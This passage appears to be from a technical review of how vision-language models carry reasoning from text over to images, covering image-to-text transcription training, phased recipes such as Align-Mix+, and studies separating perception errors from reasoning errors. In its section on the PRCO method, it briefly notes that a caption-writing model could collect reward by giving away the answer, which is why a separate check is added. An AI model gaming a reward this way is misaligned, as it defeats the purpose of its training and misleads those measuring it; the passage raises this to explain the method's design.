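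Training on images could also improve a model's performance on text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on descriptions such as "red circle, green triangle", each followed by a list that assigns an item to each shape. The model then had to name the item assigned to the red shape. With up to eight shapes, as in training, it was always right. With more than eight, its accuracy averaged 37.2%. The researchers next trained it on pictures of the coloured shapes, and then on a mixture of pictures and text, still with no more than eight shapes. Its accuracy on text describing more than eight shapes rose to 69.5%.

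To find out what had changed, Buzeta and colleagues copied internal activations from one run of the model into another and observed which answer resulted. The text-trained model mostly relied on position. It located red in, say, the third pair and then retrieved the item linked to the third pair, a method that tends to fail on longer lists. After training on pictures, it mostly matched content, going from red to circle and from circle to the item. Position is unreliable in the pictures because a shape can appear anywhere. The conference version of *Seeing to Generalize* adds that other built-in tendencies of the image encoder contribute.

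Pictures also take up many more tokens than short descriptions, so the gain might come only from training on longer inputs. Inserting meaningless tokens into the text examples raised the text-trained model's accuracy to 57.5%, so longer inputs account for part of the gain but not all of it. With both pictures and inserted tokens, accuracy reached 83.6%.

A similar change in the Qwen model could explain how it came to handle longer tables, but there are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. When Buzeta and colleagues compared released Qwen language models with their vision versions, the shift from position towards content was smallest in Qwen2.5, the generation that Park's group used. More importantly, Buzeta's recipe keeps text and pictures in separate examples, as Text+Image does, and the Qwen model reached only 4% on medium images after Text+Image training.

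The two effects together could explain the scores, with image examples making the text skill more robust and transcription connecting it to pictures. Text+Image would then lack the connection, Image-via-Text would lack some of the variety, and Mix would have both. The extra reading practice in transcription would explain the high scores of Image-via-Text and Mix about as well, without relying on any text skill. Testing the Mix-trained model on medium text would help separate these explanations. A high score would suggest a text skill that text-only training had hidden or failed to develop, while a score near 1% would suggest that the model had learned to read long runs directly from the pictures.

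## Adding hard text examples and training in phases

Linking pictures to text does little for a model that cannot solve the hard puzzles even as text. Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B could not do so on Table Readout, Grid Navigation or Visual Analogy, so Park and colleagues trained it on the hard puzzles as text, kept every training image simple, and tested it on hard images.

### Mix+, Align-Mix+ and text warm-up

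Half of the examples in Mix+ are hard puzzles given as text, with written steps and an answer. The other half is Mix, the equal blend of simple examples in text, image and Image-via-Text form. A Mix+ set of 120,000 examples contains 60,000 different hard puzzles as text and 20,000 simple puzzles, each in all three forms.

Align-Mix+ adds a short phase before Mix+, in which the model trains on 10,000 examples made from 5,000 simple puzzles. Each puzzle appears once as text and once as an image that the model must transcribe and then solve. This phase is meant to teach the model to connect the two forms before it trains on any hard puzzles.

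Text warm-up is another optional first phase, which updates only the language model, using 10,000 text examples, half simple and half hard. Park and colleagues use it to imitate starting from a stronger language model. For Consecutive Table Readout, where the model already generalises in text, all the warm-up examples are simple. When a recipe includes both optional phases, the warm-up comes first.

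The table gives the percentage of hard images solved after 120,000 examples in the main phase.

| Training | Table Readout | Grid Navigation | Visual Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple examples only | at most 25 | at most 25 | at most 25 |
| Mix+ | 64 | 92 | 35 |
| Align-Mix+ | 76 | 96 | 56 |

The model learned to solve the hard puzzles much faster when they were presented as text. With only 30,000 Mix+ examples, it solved at least 95% of hard text puzzles. Align-Mix+ uses slightly more data in total than Mix+, but it still performed better when Park and colleagues counted the examples from both phases.

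The model's mistakes show that it carried over skills from text. On hard grids, models trained only on simple examples never collected more than 50 to 70% of the objects, however long they trained. Mix+ raised the share to 90% with 30,000 examples and 96% with 240,000. In 81% of hard analogies, image-trained models failed to recognise that the two example rows vary in different attributes. Mix+ cut this error rate on images to 24%, although the model had practised the skill only in text.

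Training on hard images still worked better than Mix+ or Align-Mix+. When Park and colleagues replaced the hard text in Mix+ with hard images, the model solved 99.4% of hard images in Table Readout and 94.6% in Visual Analogy after 120,000 examples. Assuming the untrained model would have scored zero, Mix+ achieved 64% of that gain on Table Readout and 37% on Visual Analogy, and Align-Mix+ achieved 76% and 59%.

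The first phase also reduces the number of different hard puzzles needed. On Table Readout, Mix+ lost at least 10 points with half as many puzzles, each shown twice, while Align-Mix+ lost no more than 2 points with a tenth as many, each shown ten times. On Visual Analogy, Align-Mix+ kept its loss within 2 points only when each puzzle was shown no more than three times.

### Whether this is still simple-to-hard generalisation

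When the training data includes hard text examples, the image results are more exactly described as the transfer of a hard skill from text to images. They don't meet a strict definition of simple-to-hard generalisation, since the model has trained on hard instances. Park and colleagues still use the term for these results because every training image is simple.

The remaining step from simple to hard images is smaller than it may seem from the labels. In Table Readout, simple and hard tables both have 8 to 12 rows and columns, but the path through a hard table is longer and more winding. The hard text examples have also taught the model to write full-length solutions, so many of the usual obstacles to length generalisation, such as positions that never received training, matter much less. The model still has to follow a long path through an image, which it has never practised.

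The method suits a developer who has hard problems with solutions in text but few in pictures, which is common in mathematics and programming. It requires correct solutions to hard problems, whereas simple-to-hard generalisation was originally attractive for developers who had none.

### Prompting the model to transcribe first

Like models trained on Mix, those trained on Mix+ answer images without transcribing them first. But the Image and Image-via-Text examples share the same question text, so Park and colleagues could trigger transcription by starting the model's output with the word "Convert". The model then finished the sentence, transcribed the image and solved the puzzle from the transcription. They tested this on 500 hard images per model. The table gives percentages, with the number of main-phase training examples in brackets.

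| Puzzle | Training | Solved directly | Solved after "Convert" | Correct transcriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table Readout | Mix+ (240,000) | 73.2 | 96.6 | 99.2 |
| Table Readout | Align-Mix+ (240,000) | 87.6 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Table Readout | Warm-up, then Align-Mix+ (240,000) | 86.2 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Visual Analogy | Mix+ (120,000) | 35.4 | 51.8 | 47.0 |
| Visual Analogy | Warm-up, then Mix+ (120,000) | 55.2 | 62.8 | 49.0 |
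| Visual Analogy | Warm-up, then Align-Mix+ (120,000) | 73.6 | 70.2 | 49.6 |

One extra word cut the Mix+ model's failures on Table Readout from 26.8% to 3.4%, with the same weights and images. The model could already read the tables and follow hard paths in text, but it often failed to combine these skills when it answered directly. Park and colleagues say that the model internalises the conversion, meaning that it no longer has to write the text out, but the 23-point gap shows that it had done so only in part. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026) describes the problem more generally, and suggests that a model may transcribe an image accurately and still not reason about it as it would about text.

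On Visual Analogy, prompting helped the Mix+ model even though more than half of its transcriptions contained errors. The model solved 44.3% of the puzzles it transcribed wrongly, which implies that it solved about 60% of those it transcribed correctly. It can still answer correctly after a transcription error because the image stays in the sequence, where later steps can use it.

After both extra phases, prompting the model to transcribe first no longer helped on Visual Analogy. The drop from 73.6% to 70.2% is small enough to be chance, but clearly no large gap remains for transcription to close. On Table Readout, the same prompting still added more than 10 points. Transcribing first made the Mix+ model's outputs on Visual Analogy about 1.7 times as long.

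### What the first phase has to contain

Park and colleagues varied the examples in the first phase of Align-Mix+, but always used 10,000 examples and only simple puzzles. Each score is the percentage of 100 hard images that the model solved after it had also trained on the usual 120,000 Mix+ examples.

| First phase | Table Readout | Visual Analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Text and Image-via-Text (the standard choice) | 76 | 66 |
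| Image-via-Text only | 77 | 51 |
| Mix | 74 | 46 |
| Text and Image | 52 | 19 |

With 100 images, each score has a margin of error of up to ±10 points. The standard recipe scored 66% on Visual Analogy here but 56% in the main results. The differences among the first three rows on Table Readout are therefore too small to be meaningful, and the standard recipe's lead on Visual Analogy is uncertain.

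The last row is a clearer result. A first phase of text and image examples without conversion did worse than the other three on both puzzles, and its scores were below the 64% and 35% that Mix+ reached with no first phase. Splitting the training into phases evidently doesn't help by itself. The poor first phase lacked any examples that linked a picture to its text. Its direct image examples are probably not to blame, since Mix contains them too and did much better.

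Park and colleagues found that adding more examples to the first phase did not consistently raise the final score on Table Readout.

### A better text skill does not guarantee a better image score

Text warm-up helped on some puzzles. On Consecutive Table Readout, a warm-up followed by Mix closed the text-image gap that Mix alone left on hard tables. On Visual Analogy, a warm-up raised the Mix+ score on hard images from 35.4% to 55.2%. On Table Readout, however, Align-Mix+ did no better with a warm-up than without one.

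Park and colleagues tried warm-ups of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples on Visual Analogy. Longer warm-ups raised hard-text accuracy at the end of the warm-up but did not consistently raise final accuracy on hard images. The longest warm-up gave the best final accuracy with Mix+, while the shortest was best with Align-Mix+. This suggests that text skill was not the main limit. Align-Mix+ beat Mix+ at every warm-up size, so the link between pictures and text also mattered.

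*Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (2025) found a similar limit on visual maths problems. Training on examples with most of the information in the text mainly improved accuracy on text-centred questions, and the text-image gap widened as training went on. Examples that relied more on the picture narrowed the gap but lowered overall accuracy.

### Incomplete text, and transfer from images to text

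Since the usual text for Visual Analogy is incomplete, Park and colleagues also wrote an exact version, a shorthand code that describes every object separately. Mix+ did better on hard images with the exact version, but Align-Mix+ did better with the incomplete text, with or without a warm-up. Park and colleagues suggest that the code was harder to use because the model had to decipher it, but they did not test this.

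This is encouraging for pictures that are hard to describe in full, but the incomplete text still includes every attribute needed to solve the puzzle. A caption of an ordinary photograph may leave out the detail needed to answer a question.

Transfer also works from images to text. Park and colleagues trained models on hard images, with simple examples in all three forms, and tested them on hard text. With 240,000 examples, the models solved 86.0% of hard text puzzles in Table Readout and 85.6% in Visual Analogy. The corresponding figures for transfer from text to images were 73.2% and 35.4%.

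The large difference on Visual Analogy is probably because the text already lists the attribute values. A model that can solve the hard images has therefore learned nearly everything the text version requires, while one that can solve the hard text still has to learn to find those values in the images. This would also explain why hard-text accuracy was already 81.4% after 30,000 examples on Visual Analogy, but only 34.0% on Table Readout.

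### Removing the written steps

All of these recipes train the model to write out its steps. Park and colleagues tested, mainly on Visual Analogy, whether the transfer depends on this. When they removed the steps from the Mix+ phase, accuracy on hard images was 0.6%. Accuracy stayed low even when earlier phases included full steps, at 0% after a warm-up and 3.6% after a warm-up and the Align phase.

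Such a sudden change might be too much for the model, so they also removed the steps gradually. The first 30% of the Mix+ examples had full steps, the next 40% had fewer and fewer of them, and the last 30% had none. Accuracy on hard images was still between 0 and 3.4%.

In the third and most informative attempt, Park and colleagues gradually removed the steps during the text warm-up. The model then solved 97.8% of hard text puzzles without writing any steps, so it had learned to do the reasoning internally, at least for text. But after Mix+ training without steps, it solved none of the hard images. They examined its outputs and found that it treated hard images as if they were simple ones.

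The steps may matter for transfer because they are the same whether the puzzle is presented as text or as a picture. Once the model has written the first few steps, it is continuing text much like that in a hard text example. Without the steps, it has to go directly from the picture to the answer, which the text examples never trained it to do. This explanation is untested, and Park and colleagues call their ways of removing the steps preliminary, so a better method might still succeed.

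### Results on the Qwen models

Park and colleagues repeated the main experiments on two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows the percentage of hard images solved after 60,000 examples. The first row gives the best score from any recipe that used only simple examples. Image-via-Text+ is a variant of Mix+ whose simple half contains only Image-via-Text examples, so the model always transcribes the image first.

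| Training | Table Readout, 3B | Grid Navigation, 3B | Visual Analogy, 3B | Table Readout, 7B | Grid Navigation, 7B | Visual Analogy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple examples only | 10 | 22 | 1 | 17 | 29 | 0 |
| Image-via-Text+ | 90 | 58 | 48 | 88 | 67 | 44 |
| Mix+ | 86 | 91 | 27 | 66 | 85 | 17 |
| Align-Mix+ | 91 | 91 | 42 | 92 | 58 | 34 |

Hard text examples raised the score on every puzzle in both models, so the gain does not depend on the particular model. Text examples also raised the score on medium tables in Consecutive Table Readout, where the 7B model scored 72% after Mix+ training that included medium tables as text, compared with 52% after Mix.

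The evidence for the extra first phase is less consistent. It improved Visual Analogy in both models, and it raised the 7B model's Table Readout score after 30,000 examples from 13% to 93%. But it lowered the 7B model's Grid Navigation score from 85% to 58%. The drop was larger after 30,000 examples, from 69% to 36%, so the decline is unlikely to be a chance result from a single run.

Park and colleagues describe the Qwen results as generally consistent with their main ones and do not explain this exception. When they trained the 7B model on Grid Navigation at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each update, it often broke down and produced Chinese text, so they cut the rate to a quarter or a tenth and reported the better result. An extra phase might destabilise such a model, although they made the same cuts for Visual Analogy, where the phase helped.

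Always transcribing the image was a good choice on the other two puzzles but not on Grid Navigation. This may be because the written search through a hard grid is already long, and a transcription takes up part of the limited output.

### Evidence from planning problems

*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* tested training in phases without images. Each problem lists the steps of a job, how long each takes and which must come before others. The model must find the shortest time in which the job can be finished if independent steps run in parallel. The same problem can appear in ordinary words, as a graph or as Python code with its inputs.

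For example, mowing a lawn starts with fetching the mower, which takes 5 minutes. Checking the fuel takes 5 minutes and checking the parts takes 15, but both can happen at the same time. Starting the mower takes 5 minutes and mowing takes 60. The longest chain goes through the parts check, so the answer is 5 + 15 + 5 + 60 = 85 minutes.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning. After training on graphs alone, it did not recognise the same structure in word problems and just added up all the durations. Training on graphs first and words second led to much higher scores on word problems.

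| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Graphs for 40 steps, then words for 40 | 78.2 |
| Words for 80 steps | 69.8 |
| Words for 40 steps, then graphs for 40 | 43.1 |
| Graphs and words mixed together | 38.2 |

On the lawn problem, the model trained only on words followed the chain through the fuel check and answered 75 minutes, while the model trained first on graphs compared both chains and answered 85.

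The first phase helped only when it taught the skill well. After 40 steps of training on code, the model solved only 33.8% of the code problems. Another 40 steps on words brought it to 38.2% on word problems, below the 53.8% it reached after 40 steps on words with no first phase. Training without written reasoning gave almost no transfer, as in Park's experiments. With plain supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, accuracy on word problems was about 24 or 25% with or without the graph phase.

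The poor result from mixing seems to conflict with the success of Mix+, which mixes everything in one phase. Training length may explain part of the gap, because the paper describes the mixed run as 40 steps long, though it also says the budgets were equal. A more important difference may be that Mix+ includes examples that convert one form into the other, while the planning mixture has none that translate a graph into words.

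The second phase included word problems of every difficulty, so these experiments do not test whether a hard skill learned in one form transfers to another. The researchers tested harder problems separately, using training problems whose graphs had at most 14 nodes and links in total and keeping the representation the same, and reinforcement learning generalised best. Unlike the tests of Mix+, none of their tests combined harder problems with a new representation.

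### Evidence from a text-only teacher

Bousselham, Kuehne and Schmid (2025), in *VOLD*, improved a vision-language model's reasoning about images without using a single image in the new training. The student was Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the teacher was Qwen3-8B, a language model that accepts only text. In the first phase, the student learned to imitate solutions that the teacher had written to maths, coding and science problems. In the second, it wrote its own solutions to maths problems and received a reward for correct answers, while the teacher provided extra guidance on the wrong ones. This guidance adds the following term to the loss:

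$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[(1-r(y))\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here y is a solution by the student, and r(y) is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, so the term is zero for correct answers. At each step, the sum compares the next-token predictions of the teacher, π_T, and the student, π_S, given the student's text so far, hₜ. The coefficient β sets the weight of this guidance. If the student writes in a way that the teacher never would, the teacher's predictions become vague and give the student little to learn from. The first phase is meant to prevent this by making the student's writing more like the teacher's.

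To test whether the first phase was necessary, Bousselham and colleagues replaced the teacher's solutions with those of a different model, DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's guidance in the second phase then barely changed accuracy on LogicVista, a test of visual logic, which was 41.1% without the guidance and 41.2% with it. When the first phase used the teacher's own solutions, the guidance raised accuracy from 38.3% to 45.0%. The untrained student had scored 40.3%.

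The first phase also had to be long. After 500 updates the student gained nothing from the teacher's guidance, and the benefit levelled off only at around 3,000. At 256 examples per update, 3,000 updates use about 770,000 examples, counting repeats. Park's Align phase has 10,000 examples, or about 78 updates.

The first phases have different purposes, though both papers use the term "alignment". In Park's recipe, the phase links pictures to text, while in *VOLD* it brings one model's way of writing closer to another's. Its results therefore support the general idea that a later phase can depend on an earlier one, but they are not evidence for image-to-text conversion. The benchmarks also do not separate simple from hard versions of a task.

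Text-only training helped with images here, whereas Park's text-trained models scored 0% on images even in the easier analogy puzzle. This is probably because Qwen2.5-VL-3B could already answer many questions about diagrams and could combine that skill with the reasoning it learned from text. Park's models had to learn an unfamiliar puzzle from the training examples. On MMStar, a general test of vision-language models, the student's reasoning score rose from 53.5% to 55.9%, but its perception score fell from 58.4% to 54.4%. A model trained to reason on images showed the same trade-off, so the lack of images in training is probably not the cause.

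## Whether the obstacle is seeing or reasoning

Eagle-X2-Llama3-8B scored 80% on hard tables given as text and 20% on hard tables given as images. Image-via-Text training narrowed this gap, but it is not obvious why, since transcribing an image gives the model no new information.

One possible explanation is that the model misreads the image. It might mistake a 7 for a 9 or lose its place in a diagram, then reason soundly from wrong facts. The other is that the model reads the image correctly but does not apply the reasoning it uses on text.

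A simple test can help show whether a model is failing to read the image or failing to reason about it. The model transcribes the image, then tries to solve the problem in a fresh run from the transcription alone. If the model misreads the image, it will copy its mistakes into the transcription and do no better. If reasoning is the obstacle, it should do about as well as it does on the original text. A description by a stronger model should raise the score if misreading is the obstacle, but not if reasoning is.

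Both explanations can be true of the same model. Park's Mix+ model often failed on tables it could transcribe, but on hard analogies, many of its transcriptions were wrong.

### Short answers to pictures of text

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same questions as typed text and as a picture of that text. The pictures contained only words, so the models had no diagrams to interpret. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that five of the models solved. For the last column, each model transcribed the picture in one run and then solved the problem from its transcription in another.

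| Model | Text | Image | Own transcription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 94.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 94.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 68.2 |

Only the first two models had a large gap, and for both of them the transcription removed it. They could evidently read the pictures. (The two models missing from the table scored below 25% in both formats. GPT-5.2 had no gap to close, and transcribing first made it worse.)

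The models wrote much less when a problem was given as an image instead of text. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged about 122 words per answer from text and fewer than 4 from images. In one problem, a hiker has covered 6 of 12 miles in two hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour over the whole trail. From text, the model worked out that one hour remained for the last 6 miles and answered 6. From the image, it wrote only "12".

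The wording of the task may have encouraged this. The prompt told the models to put only the final answer between two tags and did not ask for any working. When Sun and colleagues added "Please think step-by-step" to the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 30.7% to 87.0% and InternVL3-8B from 42.5% to 70.6%. Most of Qwen's gap therefore came from not writing out the solution. The text runs did not include this instruction, so these scores do not show exactly how much of the gap remained.

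InternVL3-8B does not fit the pattern. On GSM8K it wrote slightly more from images than from text (142 words against 131) but still scored 35 points lower. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU it wrote about 5 words from text and 122 from images, and its accuracy fell from 59.8% with text to 33.9% with images. The MMLU answers from images were often longer because the model copied out the picture before answering, so a long answer does not guarantee that the model has reasoned.

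#### Training on the model's own text solutions

To close the gap, Sun and colleagues had each model solve training problems from text, kept the solutions that reached the right answer, and paired each one with a picture of its problem. They then fine-tuned the model to write the solution from the picture. This is self-distillation, since the model trains on its own solutions. It took about 7,000 examples and two hours on one GPU, and left the image encoder unchanged.

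After training on GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.7% of the test problems from images and 94.1% from text, shrinking the gap from 62.9 points to 1.4. Its image answers grew to about 110 words. Training on MMLU instead still cut the GSM8K gap to 8.6 points, which suggests that the model learned to write out solutions to pictured questions in general. InternVL3-8B, trained on GSM8K, improved from 33.9% to 68.0% on MMLU images. Its text score also rose, from 59.8% to 75.2%, so some of the image gain was not specific to images.

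In one control, keeping the wrong solutions in the training set lowered the score by only 1.3 points, so the habit of working through a problem seems to matter more than the correctness of the examples. But in another, training only the image encoder, with the language model frozen, also raised Qwen's image score to 85.3%. If changing either component closes most of the gap, the improvement cannot show which one caused the gap. Sun and colleagues say their evidence does not fully demonstrate causation, and each trained model comes from a single run.

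The gap that Park and colleagues found cannot be due to short answers, because their image-trained models had learned to write full solutions. Their Image training was close to self-distillation, except that a script wrote the solutions. It did not generalise well to longer tables.

### A gap that remains when the answers are equally long

The models in *Seeing Isn't Enough* were explicitly told to reason step by step, and they wrote about as much from images as from text. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 985 tokens from images and 949 from text. Scores from images and text still differed on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

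| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

With A for accuracy, the researchers split the gap into two parts:

$$A_{\text{text}}-A_{\text{image}}=(A_{\text{text}}-A_{\text{transcription}})+(A_{\text{transcription}}-A_{\text{image}})$$

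The first bracket is the loss from imperfect reading, and the second is the loss from working directly from the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the 11-point gap splits into −2 and 13, so reading errors account for none of it.

*Seeing Isn't Enough* also reports that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers were on problems it could transcribe correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so nearly all of its mistakes were bound to be on those problems. It would also have failed many of those problems if given them as text.

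The transcription test shows only that a model can read the picture when its sole task is to copy it. The same model might read less accurately when it has to solve the problem. A further experiment partly addresses this possibility by giving the models the typed problem together with the picture, so that they did not need to read the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 43.3%, compared with 50.9% from text alone, and the other three models lost about 2 points each. Misreading is an unlikely cause when the full text is available, so the presence of the picture itself seems to disturb the reasoning.

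This may be why a prompt to describe the image first did so little. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 39.9% to 52.1%, but changed the other models' scores by less than a point. The models still had the picture while they solved the problem, whereas in the transcription test they did not. Park's models did benefit from transcribing with the picture present, but they had trained on thousands of examples of doing so.

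#### Training on problems solved only from text

*Seeing Isn't Enough* proposes a method called TIGER, which starts from about 45,000 maths problems. Each model attempts every problem once as text and once as an image. TIGER keeps the problems that the model got right as text but wrong as an image, between 1,586 and 4,043 per model. It then trains the model on the images of these problems using reinforcement learning, which compares eight attempts at each problem.

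As a control, the researchers trained copies of the models on typed text versions of the same problems. The table shows the percentage of MATH-500 images solved, with the original text score for comparison.

| Model | Before training | After image training | After text training | Text score before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 37.3 | 49.9 | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 | 58.8 | 45.9 | 50.9 |
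| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3 | 64.8 | 58.5 | 63.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.9 | 82.4 | 79.3 | 75.5 |

The three smaller models gained mainly from practice on images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, practice on text alone brought 8.4 of the 11.5 points, so most of its gain probably came from better mathematics. All four models ended above their original text scores, so those scores no longer measure how much of the gap is left. The fair comparison is with each trained model's own text score.

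Before training, Qwen3-VL-8B got 133 of the 500 problems wrong despite transcribing them correctly. After training, that number fell to 77. The number it failed to transcribe stayed at 16, so better reading does not explain the gains.

A second control tested the choice of problems. InternVL3.5-1B reached 44.0% on MATH-500 images after training on randomly chosen problems, compared with 49.9% after training on the same number of selected ones. The selection may have helped for a reason other than the text-image gap. A random sample includes problems that the model always or never solves, and it learns nothing from these because all eight attempts earn the same reward. Choosing problems of medium difficulty might have worked equally well.

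In the most suggestive experiment, the researchers copied the trained Qwen3-VL-8B's representations of the image into the untrained model. This raised the untrained model's score from 70.9% to 75.2%, over a third of the full gain from training. Training apparently changed the form in which visual information reaches the reasoning step, so part of the problem may lie in the link between seeing and reasoning rather than in either one.

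### Diagrams, captions and small models

Black letters on a white background are among the easiest things for a vision-language model to read, and diagrams are much harder. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on MathVista, a collection of maths questions about charts, figures and diagrams. They attributed 51.3% of the errors to perception. The model misjudged curves, confused geometric relations and misread stem-and-leaf plots.

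They then separated seeing from reasoning completely. Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes wrote captions for the images in a set of visual reasoning problems, and the same text-only DeepSeek model, with 8 billion parameters, answered the questions from each model's captions.

| Size of the model that wrote the captions | 3B | 7B | 32B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (%) | 66.1 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 75.3 |

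Better captions raised the score by 9 points with no change to the reasoner, as the misreading explanation predicts. The score stopped improving once the captioning model passed 32 billion parameters. Either its captions already contained nearly everything the reasoner could use, or the remaining details are hard to put into words.

Some of the 9 points may come from reasoning rather than better perception, because a stronger captioner can also do some of it while writing the caption. In the training method that Tu and colleagues later propose, the captioner receives the question as well as the image. Some questions may also be answerable without the image, and a score on the questions alone would show how much the captions contributed.

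In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) tested how shrinking the language model affects perception. They joined the same image encoder to language models with 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters and gave them all the same visual training. The biggest losses were on visual tasks, although one might expect a smaller language model to lose mostly knowledge and reasoning. Going from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered performance by 48% at locating a described object in a picture and by 38% at judging which images look alike, but by much less on science and general questions.

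To find out whether this was a loss of visual reasoning or of perception, they also split the work between two models. The first was given the image and wrote down the details relevant to the question, and the second answered from those notes alone. Shrinking only the first model from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered scores by 15 percentage points on tasks like those in training and by 7 on MMStar, a general benchmark. The drop was comparable to the one from shrinking only the second model, and this held even for questions meant to test logic.

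All the models used the same encoder, so the small ones received the same visual information as the large ones. The small models lost the ability to pick out the relevant part, or perhaps only to put it into words, and this design cannot distinguish between the two. Either way, "seeing" in these systems depends a good deal on the language model.

Extra training on 950,000 captions reduced the loss. After this training, note-takers with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters led to better answers than single models of the same size that answered directly. However, the comparison favours the note-takers because they were paired with an 8-billion-parameter reasoner.

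These results are compatible with the experiments on pictures of text. When the picture is easy to read, most of the remaining gap comes from reasoning. When the picture is a diagram or the model is small, misreading is a large part of the problem, and a transcription by the same model will repeat the same misreadings.

### Why a correctly read image may arrive too late

One possible reason a model reasons worse about an image it has read is that visual information becomes available only near the end of the computation for each token. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this inside PaliGemma-3B, an 18-layer vision-language model.

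The researchers measured how much the last position in the input attends to earlier positions. Through most of the network, the average image position received less than a fifth as much attention as the average text position, and its share peaked in the second-to-last layer. But the model turns each image into 1,024 positions, so the image as a whole may receive plenty of attention throughout.

Shanbhag and colleagues also replaced the model's activations in layers 15 to 17 with those from layers 2 to 4. Doing this at the text positions changed the output drastically, with a KL divergence of 34.2 from the normal predictions, compared with only 0.20 at the image positions. They conclude that image representations arrive nearly finished and hardly change, while the model builds up its representations of the text and uses the image in later layers.

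The pasting experiment allows another reading. If the model has already copied the relevant information out of the image positions by layer 15, overwriting them will have no effect, whatever they contain. Pasting the early image activations into the middle layers had a somewhat larger effect, with a divergence of 0.89. The study is also small. Most tests used 100 to 200 images, and the only question was how many objects each image contained.

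Still, earlier research that Shanbhag and colleagues cite describes a similar problem. To answer a factual question about something in a picture, a model must first recognise the thing and then recall the fact. But it can recognise the thing too late, after the layers that recall facts have already run.

This would explain how transcription can help without adding any information. Once the model has written "Lamp, June, 7", information that first became available in the late layers of one pass enters at the first layer for every later token, so the whole network can work on it. None of these studies tests this idea directly.

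### Training that widens the gap

Training can also teach a model to neglect the picture. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* used geometry problems with fully labelled figures. Each problem has a full-text version, in which the text repeats what the figure shows, and a partial-text version, in which it does not, so the model has to use the figure. Both versions include the figure, so the performance gap between them measures reliance on it, whereas the gaps above are between two formats of the same problem.

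Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 37.8% of the full-text problems and 30.0% of the partial-text ones, which also require the figure. Reinforcement learning on full-text problems raised these scores to 74.2% and 53.8%. The gap grew from 8 points to 20 because the model improved more on full-text problems, not because it got worse at using figures. Training gave it no extra reward for looking at the figure, since the text contained everything it needed.

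Training on partial-text problems reduced the gap to 3 points, but the full-text score reached only 63.4%. Training on full-text problems first and partial-text ones second worked better, with scores of 70.6% on full text and 66.3% on partial text. The best results, 73.4% and 67.9%, came from adding a form of self-distillation again, this time by pulling the model's predictions on the partial text towards its own predictions on the full text during the first phase. The benefits were less consistent on a second geometry benchmark.

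### Captions first, images later

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer has a related weakness, because a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly. This training seems to improve mostly the reasoning. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing with You*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception errors on a visual maths benchmark by only 7.6%, while their own method, PRCO, reduced them by 39.2%.

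In PRCO one model plays two roles. As observer, it looks at the image and the question and writes a caption with the relevant evidence. As solver, it answers the question with the help of the caption. The observer writes four captions for each problem, and the solver gives eight answers for each caption. The reward for caption k is

$$r_k=(1-\ell_k)\times\frac{\text{number of correct answers given caption }k}{8}$$

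where ℓₖ is 1 if a separate language model judges that the caption gives away the answer, and 0 otherwise. Without this check, the observer could earn the reward by solving the problem itself. Training then compares each caption's reward with the average of the four.

Suppose the solver can't see the image, and the four captions lead to 6, 4, 2 and 0 correct answers. The rewards are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, with an average of 0.375, so training strongly favours the first caption over the last. If the solver can see the image and ignores the captions, it gets about 6 answers right each time. All four captions then get a reward of about 0.75, so the rewards don't help the observer learn which caption was best.

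Miao and colleagues saw this happen, so they hide the image from the solver during the first 40 of 200 training steps. This caption-first warm-up forces the model to describe the image well enough to reason from the description. The solver then gets the image back, because some relations are hard to convey in text.

The warm-up has the same aim as Park's Align phase but does not require a correct transcription of every image. PRCO needs only questions with checkable answers, and it scores a caption by its usefulness, so the caption can omit details irrelevant to the question.

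Across eight benchmarks, PRCO raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 42.5% to 49.6%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 45.5%, and a stronger variant reached 47.4%. PRCO's gain comes from the whole method, which includes the warm-up.

### Pictures that words do not capture

Converting a picture to text is safest when text can represent its content exactly. For example, a correct transcription of a word problem, a typeset table or a maze on a grid keeps all the information needed to solve it.

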